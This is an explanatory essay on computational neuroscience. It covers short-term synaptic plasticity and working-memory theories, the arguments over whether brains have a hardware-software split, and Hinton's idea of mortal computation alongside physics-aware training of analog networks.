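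A simulator could also save work by calculating $u$ and $R$ once for all the synapses of one axon, since they receive the same spikes, but this requires the synapses to have the same $U$ and time constants. Real synapses meet that condition only partly. *Information Processing with Frequency-Dependent Synaptic Connections* (Markram, Gupta and colleagues, 1998) reports that, in slices of rat cortex, one neuron's connections to two neighbours of the same type had different parameters. One axon even formed a depressing connection with one type of cell and a facilitating connection with another.

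Modeling short-term plasticity could take even less compute if only the average signal of a population matters. Tsodyks and colleagues simulated 1,000 neurons that fired irregularly, with firing rates that jumped together from 0 to 15, then 30, then 80 spikes per second. A few equations for the averages closely matched the combined current from all 1,000 spike trains. The compute needed to model short-term plasticity therefore depends on what the model has to reproduce, as well as on what synapses do.

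### Filtering and gain control

Short-term plasticity looks most like computation when a synapse's output depends on the rate of its input. Abbott and Regehr compare three connections. In the cerebellum, climbing fibres have a high release probability and respond best at the start of a burst, so they act as low-pass filters, which favour slow input. Parallel fibres in the same region have a low release probability and favour rapid input. The Schaffer collaterals of the hippocampus lie between the two and respond best to intermediate rates. Chemicals that lower the release probability can turn one kind of filter into another.

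The depressing synapse in the example passes on very little information about a steady firing rate. At 10 spikes per second, its total effect settles at about 1.05$A$ per second. At 40 spikes per second, it settles at 1.19$A$, only about 14% more, because each spike has just over a quarter of the effect it had at the lower rate. Tsodyks and colleagues put the start of this saturation at a limiting frequency of around $1/(U\tau_d)$, which is 2.5 spikes per second here. Above that frequency, the receiving neuron mostly detects changes in the rate, since the synapse needs several spikes to adjust to a new rate.

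This sensitivity to change can also make fast and slow inputs comparable. Suppose one input rises from 10 to 15 spikes per second, and another from 100 to 150. At first, each spike has the same effect as it did at the old rate, so the drive to the receiving neuron jumps by about 0.5$A$ per second in the first case and 0.6$A$ in the second, even though the second input has added ten times as many spikes. *Synaptic depression and cortical gain control* (1997), by Abbott, Varela, Sen and Nelson, describes this as gain control, in which equal percentage changes in rate produce equal responses. A neuron could also protect itself from busy inputs by becoming less excitable, but it would then respond less to every input, whereas depression weakens only the busy synapses.

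Facilitating synapses can do something closer to counting. Markram and colleagues calculated that, at low firing rates, the output of these synapses follows the current rate multiplied by the number of spikes in the recent past, over a window of about $\tau_f$. Facilitating synapses are also good at detecting bursts. Abbott and Regehr simulated a depressing and a facilitating synapse that each passed on about a quarter of the spikes in the same irregular train. The depressing synapse transmitted at fairly even intervals, while the facilitating one tended to transmit in clusters. Two cells connected to the same axon, one through each type of synapse, would have received quite different signals.

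Maass and Zador (1999), in *Dynamic stochastic synapses as computational units*, objected to network models in which only neurons compute and synapses are passive weights. Natschläger and Maass later worked out which spike train produces the largest total response in each type of synapse. When they gave each of three types of inhibitory synapse the trains that were best for the other two, the responses fell to between 64% and 98% of the maximum. A synapse's response therefore does depend on the rhythm of the spikes, but often only mildly.

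The evidence for these computations comes mostly from models fitted to recordings from brain slices. Markram and colleagues used slices from two-week-old rats in fluid with 2 millimolar calcium, slightly more than normally surrounds neurons in young rodents. Extra calcium tends to raise the release probability, so synaptic depression may be weaker in a living brain than the recordings suggest.

Long-term learning can also change the filter itself. If learning raises $A$ by 40%, every response grows by 40%, just as in an artificial network. If it instead raises the release probability $U$ by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7, the depressing synapse's first response in a train of 20 spikes per second grows by 40%, but its response after many spikes grows by only about 3%. The synapse then responds more strongly to a new signal but hardly more to a continuing one. *The neural code between neocortical pyramidal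 neurons depends on neurotransmitter release probability* (1997) reports that this probability affects how much a synapse signals the firing rate of the sending neurons rather than the coordination of their spikes. *Unified pre- and postsynaptic long-term plasticity enables reliable and flexible learning* therefore uses the Tsodyks–Markram equations for short-term changes and lets long-term plasticity adjust their baseline release parameter. At such a synapse, part of what an animal has learned is how the synapse's response varies from one spike to the next.

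### Memories that may survive without firing

Facilitation also leaves a record of recent activity, which the brain might use for working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a few seconds. The traditional explanation is persistent firing, in which neurons that represent an item keep exciting one another until the animal needs the item. In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Tsodyks proposed that facilitated synapses could hold the item instead.

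In their theory, a group of neurons that already have strong connections with one another represents an item. When the item appears, the neurons fire and their synapses facilitate, which means that they transmit more strongly than other synapses for a while. The neurons can then stop firing without losing the item. While the facilitation lasts, a general input to the whole network can make the group fire again, which recovers the item and renews the facilitation.

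A burst of spikes might affect a synapse for several seconds. In a synapse with $U = 0.2$, $\tau_f = 1.5$ seconds and $\tau_d = 0.2$ seconds, ten spikes at 50 per second raise $u$ from 0.2 to 0.86 and use up much of the available neurotransmitter. After one second of silence, the supply has almost fully recovered, but $u$ is still 0.55 for the next spike. That spike has more than two and a half times the effect it would have at a rested synapse. After three seconds of silence, the effect is still about one and a half times as large. After ten seconds without another burst, little of the increase would remain.

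The theory also offers a reason why people can keep only about four items in mind. Mi, Katkov and Tsodyks, in *Synaptic Correlates of Working Memory Capacity*, estimated that this number grows as recovery from depression becomes longer relative to the duration of a synaptic current. One can picture the groups taking turns firing. Each group must recover before it fires again, so a longer recovery leaves time for more groups to fire in between.

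In some experiments, remembered information seems to disappear from neural activity and then return. Watanabe and Funahashi recorded from the prefrontal cortex, which is important for working memory, during a task that required remembering a location. Activity related to the location disappeared during a separate attention task and returned afterwards. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* reports something similar in macaques. Before a new trial began, prefrontal activity still reflected the second stimulus of the previous trial. This trace fell to chance level when the new stimulus appeared, then returned towards the end of its presentation.

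These gaps are consistent with storage in synapses, a view associated with Mark Stokes at Oxford, but a small sample of neurons can miss activity elsewhere, and the macaque study acknowledges that other brain areas may have encoded the missing stimulus differently. To show that synapses held the information, researchers would have to change the facilitation during the silent period without changing the firing, and find that the animal forgot.

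Neuroscience News' *Holding Information in Mind May Mean Storing It Among Synapses* describes an MIT study that trained artificial neural networks on the same working-memory task as an animal. Two versions used persistent firing and two used short-term synaptic changes. Both approaches could hold the information, but only the networks with changing synapses produced activity like that recorded from real brains. This is a reason to take the synaptic theory seriously, though networks can resemble a brain's activity without sharing its mechanism.

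Monkeys and other animals often do have neurons that keep firing through the delay, and *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* cites several findings that link this persistent firing to behaviour. Errors are more common on trials with weaker firing, and the amount of firing tracks performance as experimenters make a task harder. The paper presents these findings as evidence of a causal role. But weaker firing would also produce less facilitation, so both theories predict more errors on those trials.

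The synaptic theory has more difficulty explaining memory over long delays. *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory* describes cells in the mouse hippocampus that fire throughout a delay of about 30 seconds. Facilitation with a time constant of 1.5 seconds would decay well before then unless further spikes renewed it. The paper also describes problems with the traditional network account of persistent firing, including drift caused by noise and runaway excitation, and suggests that properties of the individual cells may solve them. Short-term depression may also help, because Tsodyks and colleagues showed that it limits how strongly neurons can excite one another as they fire faster, which can give a network a steady state it would otherwise lack. Persistent firing may therefore depend on short-term plasticity even if the firing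 itself holds the memory.

Papers published since the start of 2025 still disagree about whether working memory relies on persistent firing or on silent changes in synapses. *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance* notes that researchers have not consistently found persistent activity, and that experiments only "seemed" to support the synaptic alternative. Many papers now allow for both mechanisms. In one version, firing maintains the item a person is attending to, while synapses store the others. This compromise fits much of the evidence, but it is harder to refute than either theory alone.

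Even if synapses do hold these memories, facilitation is limited as a form of learning because it depends on the sending neuron's activity and does not record which receiving neurons were active at the same time. It can mark an existing group of connected neurons, but it cannot by itself link two things that the animal has never met together. Some models solve this with rapid synaptic changes that require both neurons to fire. Abbott and Regehr noted in 2004 that such changes would make working memory more robust, but that neuroscientists knew far less about mechanisms that produce them on a scale of seconds than about long-term ones.

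### Duration, reset and later performance

The most obvious way to separate computation from learning is by how long a synaptic change lasts, as the usual division into short-term and long-term plasticity does. This division is useful for sorting experiments, but the boundary is less clear in the synapse itself.

Several forms of synaptic plasticity fall between brief facilitation and lasting potentiation. Augmentation builds up over a train of spikes and has a time constant of about 5 to 10 seconds. Post-tetanic potentiation follows a long, rapid train and lasts from 30 seconds to several minutes. Each spike adds only 1% to 15% to the strength of the synapse, but hundreds of spikes can increase it many times over. Zucker and Regehr link both forms, like facilitation, to leftover calcium. With a dividing line at one second, facilitation would count as computation and augmentation as learning,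 although the two have closely related causes. Moving the line to one hour would mean that holding a fact in mind for ten minutes never counted as learning, whatever the mechanism.

Duration is also a poor guide because a memory can outlast the physical change that stores it. An ordinary computer's main memory holds each bit as an electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, but the computer can keep programs there for months by rewriting the charges. In the theory of Mongillo and colleagues, repeated bursts can likewise preserve an item for much longer than $\tau_f$.

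Perhaps the distinction between computation and learning depends on whether the system resets. A program clears its temporary variables before a new task and keeps whatever it has saved. The Tsodyks–Markram model resets too, since with enough rest $u$ returns to $U$ and $R$ returns to 1, leaving no trace of earlier spikes. But a brain can start a new task before its synapses have returned to rest. A programmer can clear an artificial network's fast weights, which change while it processes one input sequence, before giving it the next. No known signal clears every synapse in a brain between tasks. Post-tetanic potentiation with a time constant of one minute would still have 37% of its initial strength a minute later, when the animal may be doing something unrelated. The macaques' brains kept a trace of the previous trial into the next one.

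The criterion is also hard to apply to lasting changes. Long-term depression can undo long-term potentiation, and a later experience can replace what an animal learned from an earlier one. Reversibility alone therefore does not make a change computation.

The remaining criterion, better performance later, comes closest to the everyday meaning of learning, as when practising the piano makes a person play better afterwards. But if any later benefit counts, much of the brain's moment-to-moment processing is also learning. Facilitation that holds a telephone number in mind improves performance a few seconds later. Gain control also improves later performance, because a synapse that has adjusted to a steady input is better at revealing a change in it.

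Some lasting changes are clearly learning even though they make performance worse, as when a person practises a bad technique or learns to fear something harmless. Minutes-long potentiation is also hard to classify by its effect on performance, because it strengthens a synapse after heavy use whether or not the current task benefits. The same increase might help an animal follow a continuing sound but distract it from a new one. Whether it improves performance depends on what happens next, which an observer cannot tell from the synapse.

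A more workable distinction depends on the length of the task under study. Post-tetanic potentiation with a time constant of one minute fades by less than 1% in the half second or so that a person takes to recognise a face. A simulation of that task could treat the strengthened synapse's weight as a fixed, stored parameter. During a five-minute conversation, the potentiation almost disappears. It is then a changing state, and a simulation that kept the weight fixed could go wrong.

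Facilitation and the faster forms of depression are easier to classify. They change substantially within a fraction of a second, so they can affect even the recognition of a single face. If a model needs them to produce the right output, their operations should count toward the compute needed to run the brain, even if they are also called learning. An estimate can then count slower changes that affect only later tasks separately.

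## Does a brain run a program, and where would the program be?

Anyone who sorts the changes in a synapse into computation and learning assumes that some part of the brain acts as a program, which computation runs and learning modifies. On a laptop, the program is easy to identify because it is a file. A brain has at least four candidates: the genome, the wiring between neurons, the strengths of the synapses, and the pattern of activity at a given moment. A program should determine what the machine does next, and people should be able to copy it and run it on another machine. Each candidate meets only some of these criteria.

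### The genome is too small to list the wiring

The genome looks the most like software. It is a long string of discrete symbols, cells copy it almost without error, and separate molecular machinery reads it. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compared the genome's size with that of the brain's wiring diagram.

The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome can hold at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes $10^{14}$ connections. To name the target of one connection, a list has to pick out one neuron among $10^{11}$, and this takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. The whole list therefore needs

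$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits},$$

about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. It also leaves out how strong the connections are. At the 4.1 bits per synapse that Samavat and colleagues measured, the strengths alone would fill the genome about 70,000 times over.

More careful counting narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The order of a neuron's 1,000 connections doesn't matter, so each connection takes only about 28 bits to list. Neurons also connect mostly to cells nearby. If each neuron's 1,000 partners came from only 10,000 neighbours, a connection would need less than 5 bits, but the list would still be nearly 80,000 times too long to fit in the genome. The genome also has to hold the information for building the rest of the body.

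The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify its wiring. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of its connections takes around 58,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. Zador notes that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

A mammal's genome must instead contain rules for wiring a brain, and rules can be far shorter than what they produce. A single rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", wires a grid of any size. Zador gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, given the game's rules. The instruction fits in a sentence, but the resulting network could be enormous.

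The missing $10^{15}$ bits do not measure how much a person learns, because chance can supply some of them. If a rule tells a neuron to connect to about 1,000 nearby cells of a certain type, chance can decide which ones, and the choice may not affect what the brain does. Learning the whole list of connections within the lifetime of $2 \times 10^9$ seconds that von Neumann assumed would mean storing almost 2 million bits every second.

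### What the genome leaves to experience

One popular view is that the genome specifies a learning algorithm and experience supplies the content. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a strong version, in which the cortex and most of the rest of the brain by volume learn from scratch, so they contain nothing useful about the world at first. In his view, the brainstem and hypothalamus are largely preset and provide drives and innate reactions. In machine learning terms, the genome would hold the training code and the reward signal, and the adult's synapses would hold the trained weights.

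Zador draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the size of the genome, which may seem to support this view. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate and that brains are not blank slates with a general-purpose learning algorithm. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Evolution should favour innate behaviour, since an animal that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth will usually outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up.

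In Zador's account, the wiring rules make particular things easy to learn. Rat pups form place cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to map space is innate, but the map itself depends on where they go. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* develops the idea with artificial networks, treating the genome as a lossy compression of the network's weights. Evolution is the outer loop, which adjusts the genome, and learning is the inner loop, which runs within each lifetime. The paper suggests that the compression itself is useful because it favours simple circuit patterns that the brain can reuse.

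Byrnes and Zador disagree less about humans than this suggests. Byrnes accepts innate drives, and Zador calls humans an outlier for the time they spend learning. They disagree about how much useful structure the cortex has before any experience. Counting bits cannot settle that, because a few megabytes would be enough for a learning algorithm and also for many innate circuits.

On either view, the genome is not the program that an adult brain runs. Identical twins have almost the same genome but different memories. Cells also take minutes or longer to make a protein from a gene, which is much too slow for choosing the next word in a sentence. The genome is more like a program for building a machine that then does most of its work without it, although cells still use the genome for repairs and to make some long-term memories last.

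### Wiring, strengths and activity

A brain's wiring and synaptic strengths together are the closest thing it has to a trained network's file of weights. In an artificial network, a missing connection is the same as a weight of zero. A table with an entry for every pair of neurons in the brain would have $10^{22}$ entries, and only about one in 100 million would be nonzero. Zador therefore thinks most of the information lies in which neurons connect, and much less in how strongly they connect.

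Even if this table could be read out of a brain, it would count as a program only if the rest of the machine were standard. The units in a layer of an artificial network all apply the same function, but neurons are not standard in this way. Fitch, in *Cellular computation and cognition*, compares the processing capacity of a single neuron to that of an entire neural network model from the 1990s, and lists the shape of the dendrites and chemical marks on the cell's DNA as places where neurons store information. The table would need extra columns for such things, much as the Tsodyks–Markram model needs four parameters for each synapse instead of one weight. It would still be a program with those columns, but nobody knows how many it would need.

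A more radical objection is that the table is the wrong thing to read. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* discusses Gallistel and King's argument that the brain must be able to do whatever a Turing machine does. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that stores symbols on a tape and reads them back later, so by this argument the brain must also have a memory that can store and retrieve symbols. If such a memory existed inside cells, brains would be much more like stored-program computers than they appear to be.

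But a system of changing synapses could, in theory, do the same job. *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity* describes a network that simulates a two-counter machine, which can in principle carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Synaptic strengths represent both the machine's state and the numbers in its counters, and two spike-timing rules update them. The model needs infinitely many levels of synaptic strength to count without limit, whereas Samavat and colleagues found about 24 in real synapses. The model weakens the claim that synapses could not act as this kind of memory, but it is not evidence that they do.

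The remaining candidate, the pattern of activity, is the best guide to what the brain will do in the next moment. If each neuron either fires or stays silent in a given millisecond, the pattern contains at most $10^{11}$ bits. But activity cannot hold everything a person knows. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient can later wake with old memories intact. Activity is therefore more like a computer's temporary variables than its saved programs.

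| Candidate | Rough size in bits | How quickly it changes | Can anyone copy it into another brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | $6 \times 10^9$ | barely in a lifetime | yes, but only by growing a new brain |
| Wiring | up to $4 \times 10^{15}$ | days to years | no |
| Synaptic strengths | $4 \times 10^{14}$ | milliseconds to years | no |
| Activity | up to $10^{11}$ at any moment | milliseconds | only roughly, for example through speech |

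### Following written instructions

People can also run programs in a much more literal sense. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job title for people who carried out long calculations by following written rules. These rules are separable from any brain. A clerk can copy them for a colleague, who will get the same answer, and a programmer can translate them for a laptop.

*The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) proposes how neurons might run a program. The theory combines a fast parallel system with a slow serial one. The serial system consists of productions, which are rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". In each cycle, many neurons process the situation in parallel, which supplies evidence for the different productions. Groups of accumulator neurons add up the evidence and compete until one production wins. The winning production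 changes what the sensory and memory neurons represent, which creates a new situation for the next cycle. Neuroscientists already thought that accumulator neurons select movements, and the theory extends their role to choosing steps of thought.

Suppose someone is adding 47 and 38. Recognising the digits takes a great deal of parallel processing that the person isn't aware of. A production for adding the digits in the right-hand column wins, and memory neurons then represent 15. That representation supports a different production, which keeps the 5 and carries the 1. The next cycle moves to the left-hand column.

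Even this simple sum requires the brain to keep a value somewhere and find it again. Zylberberg, Paz and Roelfsema (2013), in *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations*, built a model network that can set a variable to a value, such as $x = 5$, retrieve the value, and check whether two variables are equal. It uses pointers, which indicate where a value is without containing the value. The network could do simplified arithmetic and solve block-stacking puzzles. This shows that a circuit based on the organisation of the cortex could run such programs, though real brains may do it differently.

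People may also use something like programs when nobody has given them instructions. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* tests the idea that people remember a sequence as an expression in a simple mental language, with operations such as joining, repeating and nesting. The eight tones AABBAABB become "two As then two Bs, played twice". An irregular sequence of the same length has no such short description, so it should be harder to remember.

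These programs are software in a brain, but they make up only a small part of what it does, and they rely on skills they don't contain. The instruction to fold in the egg whites works only for a cook who already knows how to fold. The programs also run very slowly. A person doing arithmetic on paper might manage one step per second, while Carlsmith's estimate for the whole brain was $10^{15}$ operations per second. Counting only the program's steps would miss nearly all the processing that makes each step possible.

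### The case for a usable split

People who defend a hardware-software split in the brain claim that scientists can describe what a brain computes without describing everything it is made of. They rarely claim that evolution designed the split.

The neuroscientist David Marr set out the best-known scheme of this kind in *Vision* (1982). He distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level is what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level is how it represents the information and which steps it takes, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. A cash register, for example, adds prices because shops charge customers the total for their items. It may represent the prices as decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying as needed, using either gears or a chip.

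Marr's levels fit parts of the brain quite well. For a depressing synapse, gain control belongs to the computational level, the Tsodyks–Markram equations describe the algorithm, and either a shortage of vesicles or less responsive receptors can implement it. This is a usable split between function and material that nobody designed, but the same approach may not work for a whole brain.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues more generally that physical computation always uses medium-independent vehicles, meaning signals whose physical composition does not matter to the computation. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, distinguishes this from multiple realizability, the weaker idea that different mechanisms can perform the same function. Mousetraps are multiply realizable because they can use a spring or a cage, but any mousetrap has to act physically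 on a mouse. A program for adding numbers can run on any material whose parts can take on enough distinguishable states and affect one another in the right way.

Piccinini thinks that neural signals are medium independent too. The same spike pattern could occur in another material, and artificial networks can imitate some of what the visual system does. The philosopher Zoe Drayson defends a similar position by defining computation as the implementation of a formal system, a set of symbols and rules not tied to any particular material. The chemistry of neurons affects how they carry out a computation, but the same is true of the silicon in a chip.

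Chirimuuta replies that this protects the claim by removing its content. If computation is medium independent by definition, someone still has to show that the brain implements a formal system. A neuroscientist's model does not show this, because it leaves out details for convenience, and the brain may be using some of them. She also points out that a program that could in principle run on another machine is of little interest if that machine would have to be as large as Asia.

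### The case against a split

Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2024) take the opposing view in *The hardware is the software*, denying that human brains and bodies are hardware running software. They raise the point to help engineers choose which ideas to borrow from neuroscience. Because the physics of brains differs from that of computer chips, they recommend ideas that do not depend on the brain's physics, or that suit electronics and light-based hardware. This advice assumes that at least some of what brains do can be described apart from their material, so the title overstates their position.

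Ari Schulman argues in an essay for The New Atlantis that the hardware-software split works in computers because engineers build them in layers, from transistors up to the user interface. Each layer is causally closed, which means its behaviour can be explained without looking at the layers above or below. Schulman calls the mind a "tangled hierarchy" instead, because changes in the brain's structure and chemistry affect thought, and thought in turn changes the brain.

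He also objects to the common assumption that a neuron is a black box that a chip could replace. No designer has supplied a neuron's specification, so researchers have to infer what it does from observation and can never be sure they have included everything. He asks whether a replacement that was 95% or even 99.9% accurate would be enough.

The accuracy problem is less severe if the errors are random, because brains already cope with unreliable synapses. A small error that always goes in the same direction could do more damage, since averaging would not remove it. The evidence for a tangled hierarchy is ambiguous. A drug that changes someone's mood shows that chemistry matters, but a modeller may be able to represent the drug as a 20% drop in release probability at certain synapses, without tracking molecules. Schulman himself accepts that the mind persists while the brain's particles are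 replaced, and he takes this as a sign that the higher level has some independence.

Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) is harder to answer because it starts from an assumption that defenders of the split share. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, so anything that does the same job will be in the same state. Cao accepts this and looks at how detailed the job is. ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between them. Outside the cell, it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and makes animals sleepy. Inside the cell, it is a source of cyclic AMP, which can alter a neuron's response in less than a second. A replacement neuron would have to detect and respond to many such molecules, and Cao suspects that few materials other than the original ones could do all this.

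This seems right for a replacement that has to work among living neurons. A part that receives adenosine from its neighbours must have something that detects it. It is less clear for a computer that simulates the whole brain, where adenosine can be a number that other parts of the program read. The simulation doesn't need the right chemistry, but each extra molecule it includes requires more computation.

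Chirimuuta's own argument is about practical feasibility. She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material, and if the description accounts for all the system's known functional capacities. For a brain, she counts only cognitive capacities. Current artificial networks meet the first condition but not the second, since they leave out nearly all the chemistry. A molecule-by-molecule description might meet the second but would take far too much computation to run.

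Chirimuuta does not think a description between these extremes will meet both conditions, because evolution had to use resources efficiently. Suppose people use the position of an arm to send signals. If only "up" and "down" count, one arm carries 1 bit. If the receiver can tell 16 angles apart, the same arm carries 4 bits, but the code depends on how arms move and is harder to transfer to, say, a lamp. A system that uses few of its physical properties to carry information wastes capacity in the same way. Brains need a lot of energy and material, so she expects evolution to have used whatever properties were available, which would leave few details that a model can safely omit.

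The argument makes it likely that the brain uses some surprising details, but it doesn't establish how many. Natural selection also favours brains that keep working when temperature, blood chemistry and individual molecules vary, and a brain can do this only if its behaviour is insensitive to much of that variation. Chirimuuta herself says that most analogue computers are practically medium independent, even though they exploit physical properties more fully than digital ones do. She also cites Arkhipov and colleagues, who found in 2018 that an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

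She argues only that copying the brain's algorithms onto digital hardware is not a feasible way to reproduce the full set of human capacities, including consciousness. She allows that artificial networks may have a different, "alien" kind of intelligence. Her argument therefore bears much more on the compute needed to reproduce a brain than on the compute needed to match it at a particular task.

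Several theories of consciousness also deny the split between hardware and software. Biological naturalism, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, holds that consciousness is inseparable from the distinctive properties of living brains and bodies. If the view is correct, a program could reproduce everything a brain does and still lack experience, but this would not change how many operations the program needs to produce the same behaviour.

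Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* summarises Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru's claim that brains save energy by processing information in a way that is "scale-inseparable" and depends on the substrate. On their view, molecules, cells and whole networks affect one another so closely that no level can be modelled alone. They also hold that brains combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous processes in the fluid around and inside cells. According to Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, a machine with a mind like ours might need computing that is "not layered neatly into software on hardware". Milinkovic and Aru reject the split between software and hardware but still hold that brains compute.

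### From no designed split to no computational description

Brains could lack software and still have an adequate computational description, though some critics conclude otherwise. A storm has no program, but forecasters simulate storms well enough to predict rain. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines* states that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system whose defining equations are known. By that principle, a computational description of brains exists if they obey known physics.

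This point gives almost no support to defenders of the split, because the same principle applies to a thrown ball, and it allows for a simulation of every atom in the brain that no computer could ever run. The dispute is also partly about the word "computer". Computer scientists generally use it for any physical system that could, given enough time and memory, compute whatever is computable, which includes a person with a pencil and unlimited paper. Other people usually mean a machine that follows a list of instructions and keeps its memory in a separate place, which a brain clearly is not. Neither definition determines how much detail a model of the brain needs.

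The useful claim is that some description much coarser than molecules predicts what a brain will do, including how it learns, closely enough for a given purpose. This condition is called scale separation, and it can hold without a designed program. For example, a gas has no software, but engineers can predict its pressure from its temperature and volume without following its molecules.

Evolution can produce a clean separation between a code and the machinery that reads it, as it did with the genome. Bacteria can make human insulin from a human gene, although the two lineages separated billions of years ago. Organisms have to copy their genes to pass them on, but there was no similar pressure to make one animal's synapses readable by another animal's brain. People did benefit from passing on what they knew, and they acquired language, which transfers a small part of that knowledge without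 copying synapses. The lack of a designer is therefore weak evidence against a hardware-software split in brains, and the lack of any need to copy them is somewhat better evidence.

To show that brains have a hardware-software split, defenders of the idea would have to choose a level of description and list the quantities in it. They would then have to measure those quantities in a real circuit and build a model that predicts how the circuit responds and learns under conditions the model was not fitted to, such as a different temperature or an unfamiliar drug. Even if they succeeded, they would have shown only that people can describe a brain's program. Running it on another machine would also require reading the details from a particular brain.

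Opponents would have to show more than that certain molecules affect neurons, since a coarse model can often account for such effects with its existing parameters. A convincing experiment would hold the model's quantities fixed while changing something finer, such as the location of ATP within a cell, and find that the animal's behaviour changed in a way that mattered. If adding one more variable to the model repaired the prediction, the split would still hold, with a slightly more complex model. If each repair exposed another missing detail, the opponents would be right. Chirimuuta also suggests estimating the computation needed to simulate both the chemical and electrical signals in a single circuit. The result would indicate whether a faithful simulation is merely beyond today's computing resources or would need resources on a cosmic scale.

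## Why can a digital network be copied exactly when a brain cannot?

A trained network's weights are a file that anyone can copy, but nobody can yet read out what a particular brain has learned. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of neural networks, argues that digital computers use extra energy to make exact copying possible, and that brains run on much less power because they do without it.

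### Energy in exchange for copies

A digital circuit treats any voltage in one range as a 0 and any voltage in another range as a 1. Two chips with slightly different flaws therefore give the same answer, as long as every voltage lands in the right range. This requires precise manufacturing and enough power to switch the transistors cleanly, but it lets the same model run on physically different machines. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls such a model immortal because its owner can load it onto another machine if one breaks.

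An analog circuit uses continuous voltages directly. The current through a component equals the voltage $V$ across it times its conductance $G$, which is how easily it lets current through. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the total current in wire $i$ is

$$I_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\, V_j.$$

A grid of adjustable resistors can compute the weighted sums in a neural network layer in one step, with conductances as weights and voltages as activations. A simple digital multiplier has to combine each bit of one 16-bit number with each bit of the other, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 bit operations. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of one of his lectures, gives the same factor of 256 for the saving per multiplication. This factor counts bit operations rather than energy, and an analog circuit loses some of its advantage whenever it converts signals to digital form and back.

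The drawback is that real conductances never exactly match what the engineer specified. A learning procedure that runs on the device can adapt to these deviations and even exploit them, but the learned values are then tied to that device. Hinton named this mortal computation in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* quotes him as saying that the values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance".

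Suppose a circuit adds up 100 inputs, 55 with a weight of +1 and 45 with a weight of −1, so the correct total is 10. Each component deviates randomly from its setting by about 5%. If an engineer installs the ideal weights, the typical error in the total is $0.05 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$. Training on the device could remove this error by setting each weight slightly high or low. But if the engineer copies the adjusted weights to a second circuit, the corrections for the first circuit become errors, which add to the second circuit's own deviations. The typical error is then $\sqrt{2} \times 0.5 \approx 0.7$, compared with 0.5 if the engineer had installed the ideal weights.

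Unlike two circuits of the same design, two people's brains do not have matching components. Their neurons and connections differ, so a synapse in one brain usually has no counterpart in the other to which its strength could be copied.

### Training a device without an exact model of it

To train a network, a learning procedure has to work out how changing each weight would affect the error at the output. The standard method, backpropagation, starts at the output and works backwards. In a network with only one unit in each of two layers, let $h = f(w_1 x)$ and $y = w_2 h$. If the target is $t$ and the error is $E = \frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, then

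$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = (y - t)\; w_2\; f'(w_1 x)\; x.$$

The correct change to the first weight depends on the second weight and on the slope of $f$. In a deep network, it depends on the weights and slopes of every later layer. A graphics processor has all this information because its memory holds the weights and a programmer defined $f$. In an analog device, the actual weights and $f$ differ from the specification, so backpropagation needs an accurate model of that particular device.

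*Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm for arbitrary physical systems* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021) tested how accurate the model has to be. One of its networks sent laser pulses through a crystal. Each pulse's spectrum encoded both the data and the adjustable parameters, and the crystal mixed the pulse's frequencies to produce an ultraviolet pulse, whose spectrum was the output. The network had five such layers and about 250 physical parameters, and its task was to tell seven spoken vowels apart.

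The group first trained the network in a simulation and then transferred the parameters to the real optics. The simulation was very accurate and included the noise, but the real network classified at most about 40% of the vowels correctly, compared with about 14% for guessing. Small errors in each simulated layer had fed into the next.

Physics-aware training sends each example through the real optics and uses the simulation only to estimate how to change the parameters. The network therefore learns from its real errors, and the estimated changes only have to be in roughly the right direction. This raised accuracy to 93%. The same method trained a vibrating metal plate to recognise handwritten digits with 87% accuracy, and a transistor circuit to do so with 93% accuracy.

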